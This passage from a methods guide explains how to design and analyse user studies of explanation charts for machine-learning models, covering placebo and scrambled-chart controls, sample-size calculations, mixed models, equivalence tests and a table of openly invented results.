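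Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a meal-planning app. Thirty people used the app on behalf of a mother who disliked salad, and it recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people given no explanation chose the salad. Four of the ten given real explanations chose it, as did four of the ten given empty ones, such as that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Groups of ten are too small to settle much, but the experiment shows why a study needs a placebo. Without one, researchers can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving an explanation.

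A placebo also shows what people score when a chart contains no information, which may differ from chance. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people bar charts for pairs of models that predict Airbnb prices, and asked which model was more accurate. Some people saw bars showing random numbers. They should have been right half the time, but on one of two versions of the data they were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they picked whichever model had the smaller error in the example on the screen, which gave the right answer in six of the ten questions. People who saw SHAP bars for the same data were right 69.5% of the time, which is 19.5 points above chance but only 9.3 points above the score with random bars.

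A full comparison needs a no-chart group as well as a placebo group. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 Americans choose the best age for fictional people to claim their state pension. During practice, some got useful explanations (this person will live long, so they should file later), some got empty ones (filing at 70 produces the most benefits), and some got none. In a later test without help, their choices were off by 2.52, 3.05 and 2.87 years respectively. The group given useful explanations was significantly more accurate than the group given empty ones, but not than the group given none, although it earned larger bonuses than both. With only the placebo for comparison, the case for the useful explanations would have looked stronger than it was. Satisfaction with the software was about the same for both kinds of explanation.

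Shymanski and colleagues also argue that random or false explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline, because they differ from empty ones. A scrambled chart is false, so people who believe it could do worse than people with no chart. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested for this effect in three image tasks. One group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of each picture without using the model. In the last of three test sessions, this group correctly predicted the model's output less often than people without maps when the images showed wolves and huskies (61.4% against 62.9%) or two species of fox (48.5% against 58.8%). They did slightly better than people without maps when the images showed leaves (80.2% against 78.6%). Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for that is weak,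 because each group had only about 30 people and the results went in both directions, but the risk is still worth planning for.

People may also distrust a chart that looks absurd. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), fewer people followed an AI's judgement of Eurovision songs when it came with bogus explanations. A scrambled chart that links cats to floor area could cause the same distrust, and the real chart would then outperform it only because it looked sensible.

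### A model that makes the scramble fair

A designer can avoid both problems by writing the model for the study. Like the four-feature model used earlier, this model is a formula with known interactions, so there is no doubt about whether the chart is faithful. It prices apartments from eight yes-or-no features, which form 28 pairs. Four of the pairs interact, with joint effects from €10,000 to €40,000. The designer picks those four at random so that the real chart looks no more sensible than a scrambled one.

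Each of the 20 main questions asks people to predict a change. For example, one question could be, "Without the park, the model's price for this apartment would fall by €20,000. Would it fall by the same amount if the building banned cats?" If the model's park and cat features interact, the correct answer is "a different amount." That is the answer to ten of the questions, and "the same amount" is the answer to the other ten, so anyone who always gives the same answer scores 50%.

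This balance also keeps the scrambled chart from pushing scores below chance. After a random shuffle, any given pair has a 4/28, or one in seven, probability of having a ribbon. Someone who reads the scrambled chart perfectly and believes it will be right on one-seventh of the "different" questions and six-sevenths of the "same" questions, which averages 50%. If the designer made every scrambled ribbon wrong, the same person would get none of the "different" questions and five-sixths of the "same" questions right, or about 42% overall. The scramble should therefore be random, with a new shuffle for each person so that the result doesn't depend on a single shuffle.

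The designer can score the scrambled group's answers twice, once against the model and once against the chart each person saw. If the group scores 50% against the model but 85% against its own charts, its members read the ribbons well and believed them. If it scores 50% on both, they ignored the ribbons or failed to understand them. After the study, the experimenter should tell everyone in this group that their chart was wrong.

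### From recruitment to the last question

The participants should resemble the chart's intended readers. For a public report, that means adults with no training in machine learning. Each person goes through the same steps:

1. They read about the task and take a short comprehension check, which involves no chart. Anyone who fails twice leaves.
2. The software assigns them to a group at random.
3. They spend five minutes studying example predictions and learning to read their chart or list. The no-chart group spends the full five minutes on the examples.
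4. They answer the 20 questions in a random order, with any chart still on the screen, and say after each answer how likely it is to be right.
5. They answer a few further questions about what the ribbons measure and what the chart can't show.

Each participant should see only one chart, because practice with a first chart can help with the second, as it did in the study by Collaris and colleagues.

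Baer and colleagues also screened people before assigning them to groups, which matters because screening afterwards can make a chart look better than it is. Suppose a quarter of the chord group can't read the chart and scores 50%, while the rest score 66%. The group's average is 62%. If the experimenter then removes everyone who fails a quiz on the chart, the average rises to 66% only because the people who couldn't read it are no longer counted. Attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, can come after assignment if they don't involve the chart.

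For the same reason, the analysis must keep people in their assigned groups. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) gave some participants a tool for trying out their own sentences on a classifier, but 21.3% of them never used it, and the analysis counted them with the participants who had no tool. That compares people curious enough to use the tool with everyone else, so a difference could come from their curiosity instead of the tool.

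Payment affects effort too. In the pilot for the chess experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), participants earned a bonus only for puzzles they solved without error, and they stopped taking care once they had made a mistake. The researchers then switched to deducting 20% of a puzzle's bonus for each mistake. In the chord diagram study, a small payment for every correct answer would similarly give people a reason to stay careful after a mistake.

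The experimenter should publish the plan before collecting any data (preregistration). The plan should name the main outcome (accuracy on the 20 questions), the comparisons, the number of people, the rules for excluding anyone, and the smallest difference that matters. With five groups and several outcomes, someone who chooses the comparison after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favours the chart.

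### How many people to recruit

The number depends on how much people's scores vary. If each group has n people and the standard deviation of their scores is SD, the uncertainty in the difference between two group averages, called its standard error, is

SE = SD × √(2 / n)

A difference is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference will vary around the true one, so a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Setting the true difference δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

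n = 2 × 2.80² × SD² / δ²

Detecting a 10-point difference (δ = 0.10) with a standard deviation of 0.20 requires 2 × 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.01 ≈ 62.7, or 63 people per group. With a standard deviation of 0.237, the result is 88.1, or 89 people per group and 445 in all.

The larger standard deviation, .237, is the safer one to plan with. Baer and colleagues found it among people who saw fully correct explanations. They had planned for .173, assuming that scores would spread evenly between 35% and 95%, but the scores split into a high cluster and a low one, as scores with a chord diagram might. An experimenter who planned for .173 would recruit 47 people per group. If the true standard deviation were .237, that study would have only about a 53% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

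Asking more questions helps much less than recruiting more people, because most of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people. Some of it is luck on individual questions, and doubling the test to 40 questions would halve only that part. If all questions are equally hard, this would reduce the standard deviation from .237 to about .228, and the study would still need 82 people per group.

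Testing several comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. If the experimenter divides the 5% significance threshold among three main comparisons, the required sample rises from 89 to 118 people per group. Collaris and colleagues corrected for their three comparisons, while Baer and colleagues didn't correct for their five because each addressed a separate question. Either choice is defensible if the experimenter makes it before seeing the data.

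### Allowing for people and questions

Each group of 89 people gives 1,780 answers, but answers from the same person are not independent. Someone who misunderstands the ribbons will get many questions wrong for the same reason, so n in the standard error formula is the number of people. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, planned their study around 546 guesses per group, although each person made ten. Their analysis allowed for differences between people, but planning around the number of answers can make a study look larger than it is.

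Questions differ as well. A statistical model can include both kinds of difference:

log-odds of a correct answer = group + person + question

The group term is the effect the study is meant to measure. The person term is higher for people who tend to do well, and the question term is higher for easy questions. The software treats people and questions as samples from larger populations, because the designer wants to know how other people would do on other questions. In the Airbnb experiment, Dinu and colleagues used a model of this type and found that differences in difficulty between questions affected the answers more than nearly any other factor did.

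A chart may also help with some questions and not with others. For example, the thick ribbons that join strong pairs are easier to find than the thin ones that join weak pairs. The analysis should therefore let the group effect vary from question to question. Otherwise, a large gain on three easy questions could look like a general benefit. The results should then be converted back to percentage points, since few readers can picture a difference in log-odds.

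### When the difference is not significant

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. For example, with only 20 people in each group, the chord group might score two points higher than the scrambled group, with a 95% interval for the difference from −13 to 17 points. That interval is too wide to show that the two charts work equally well.

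Lukassen and colleagues, who used language models as readers, checked whether their results showed that the explanation had no effect or were merely inconclusive. They counted a change of up to about five points either way as no effect, and required a 95% probability that the true effect was that small. When they compared readers who had all the explanatory material with readers who had none, the probability was only 34.8%. They had found no clear benefit, but they could not conclude that the explanation had no effect.

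A non-inferiority test asks whether one option could be worse than another by more than a set margin. With a margin of 10 points, the chord diagram passes against the list if the whole interval for its shortfall lies below 10. The same reasoning can rule out a benefit. If the whole interval for the chord diagram's lead over the scrambled chart lies below 10, correct ribbons don't add 10 points. (Baer and colleagues used a one-sided 5% test, which is slightly easier to pass than requiring the whole 95% interval to lie inside the margin.)

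Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes. A significant difference is meaningful if the interval includes values as large as the margin, and small if it doesn't. A non-significant difference is inconclusive if the interval includes such values, and negligible if it doesn't.

The equivalence margin has to be smaller than any benefit worth having. In the pension test, Shymanski and colleagues found that people with empty explanations and people with none performed equivalently, within a margin of half a year. But useful explanations had improved on no explanation by only 0.35 years, so a difference that large would also have fallen within the margin. A narrower margin requires more participants. With 89 people per group and no true difference, the study has about an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of 10 points. Ruling out a difference of five points with the same chance would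 require 353 people per group.

### A set of invented results

The following results are invented. Each group has 89 people, and the standard deviation is .237 in every group.

| Group | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No chart | 60% | 62% |
| Scrambled chart | 60% | 74% |
| Chord diagram | 62% | 75% |
| Heat map | 67% | 73% |
| Ranked list | 70% | 72% |

The standard error of a difference is 0.237 × √(2 / 89) ≈ 0.036, so each 95% interval extends about seven points either way.

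| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chord diagram minus scrambled chart | 2 points | −5 to 9 | Negligible |
| Chord diagram minus no chart | 2 points | −5 to 9 | Negligible |
| Chord diagram minus heat map | −5 points | −12 to 2 | Inconclusive |
| Chord diagram minus ranked list | −8 points | −15 to −1 | Meaningfully worse |

The chord diagram may help a little, but the study rules out a benefit as large as 10 points over the scrambled chart. People with the list did better, so they could use the information about pairs when it came as text, which suggests that the drawing is the problem. The heat map could be anything from slightly worse than the chord diagram to much better, and narrowing that range would take a larger study.

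The list's advantage has a p-value of about .026, which is significant at the 5% level but not if the experimenter divides the 5% among three comparisons. Treating the 1,780 answers per group as independent would give an interval of −1 to 5 points for the chord diagram's lead over the scrambled chart, less than half as wide as the correct one.

The confidence results count most against the chord diagram. People who saw it were 13 points more confident than people without a chart, but hardly more accurate. The scrambled chart raised confidence by almost as much, so the increase came from seeing a ring of ribbons, not from what the ribbons showed. List readers were also more confident than people without a chart, but they were more accurate too.

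### What each pattern would mean

In the next table, "same" means that the interval rules out a difference of 10 points.

| Accuracy with the chord diagram | Confidence with the chord diagram | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than with no chart and with the scrambled chart | Close to accuracy | The ribbons help, and people know how far to trust their answers |
| Higher than with both | Far above accuracy | The ribbons help, but the chart needs a clear statement of its limits |
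| Same as with the scrambled chart, higher than with no chart | Any | Having a chart helps, perhaps through extra effort, but correct ribbons add little |
| Same as with no chart, higher than with the scrambled chart | Any | Wrong ribbons mislead people, but correct ones add little to the examples |
| Same as with both | Higher than with no chart | The chart makes people surer without making them better, so it should go |
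| Same as with both | Same as with no chart | The chart is decoration |
| Lower than with the list | Any | The list is the better choice, whatever the other comparisons show |
| Intervals too wide to rule out 10 points | Any | The study needs more people |

A display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Perceived System Predictability*, people learned how a simple program classified sentences as positive or negative. Some saw the importance of each word as shading, and others saw the same numbers as bars. Those with the shading rated the program as significantly more predictable, but the type of display had no significant effect on how well people predicted it. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people's predictions got worse while their ratings stayed about the same.

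We can't tell which row of the table applies from people's ratings of their own understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), the average rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 when visualizations came with explanations written by a language model, an increase consistent with almost any row.

### Experts, real models and real decisions

Few designers can recruit 445 doctors or loan officers, so with experts it makes sense to drop groups and keep the most important comparison, such as the chord diagram against the list. Each expert can also use both displays, each with a different model, and half the experts can start with the list. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, this design needs 45 experts to detect a 10-point difference, instead of 178 split between two groups. The drawback is that practice with the first display may help with the second.

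A comparison still needs the scrambled chart when the participants are experts. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts judged whether they would trust a model. Misleading explanations led experts to trust it, although those who saw its actual workings found it untrustworthy. Their trust seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. An auditor reading a chord diagram could make the same mistake by checking only that no thick ribbon touches "gender". The study should also measure expertise directly, because in the chess experiment Shymanski and colleagues found no evidence that people's ratings of their own skill were related to how well they played.

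With a real model, the designer checks that the chart is faithful, then gets the right answers by running the model on altered cases. The designer should test the chord diagram on several models, including one with many weak interactions, because the benefit of an explanation can vary greatly between tasks. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, the best method raised accuracy in the last session from 62.9% to 84.1% for telling wolves from huskies, where the model relied on the background. No method helped significantly for telling two kinds of fox apart. In the analysis, the designer should treat the models as another source of variation.

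In real decisions, people usually see the model's prediction and can use it without understanding the model. Chu and colleagues had 1,058 people guess ages from photographs. On their own, people were wrong by 10.0 years on average. Seeing the model's guess reduced this to 8.4 years. The average error was 8.0 years when people also saw a faithful map of the pixels behind the guess, and 8.7 when the map was random, but neither differed significantly from the guess alone. People rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for reasonableness, compared with 5.37 for the faithful ones.

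A decision study needs a group that sees the prediction without a chart. It should also count separately how often people follow the model when it is right and how often they overrule it when it is wrong. A chart that only makes people trust the model more will raise the first figure and lower the second. If the model is usually right, people's average accuracy will still go up.
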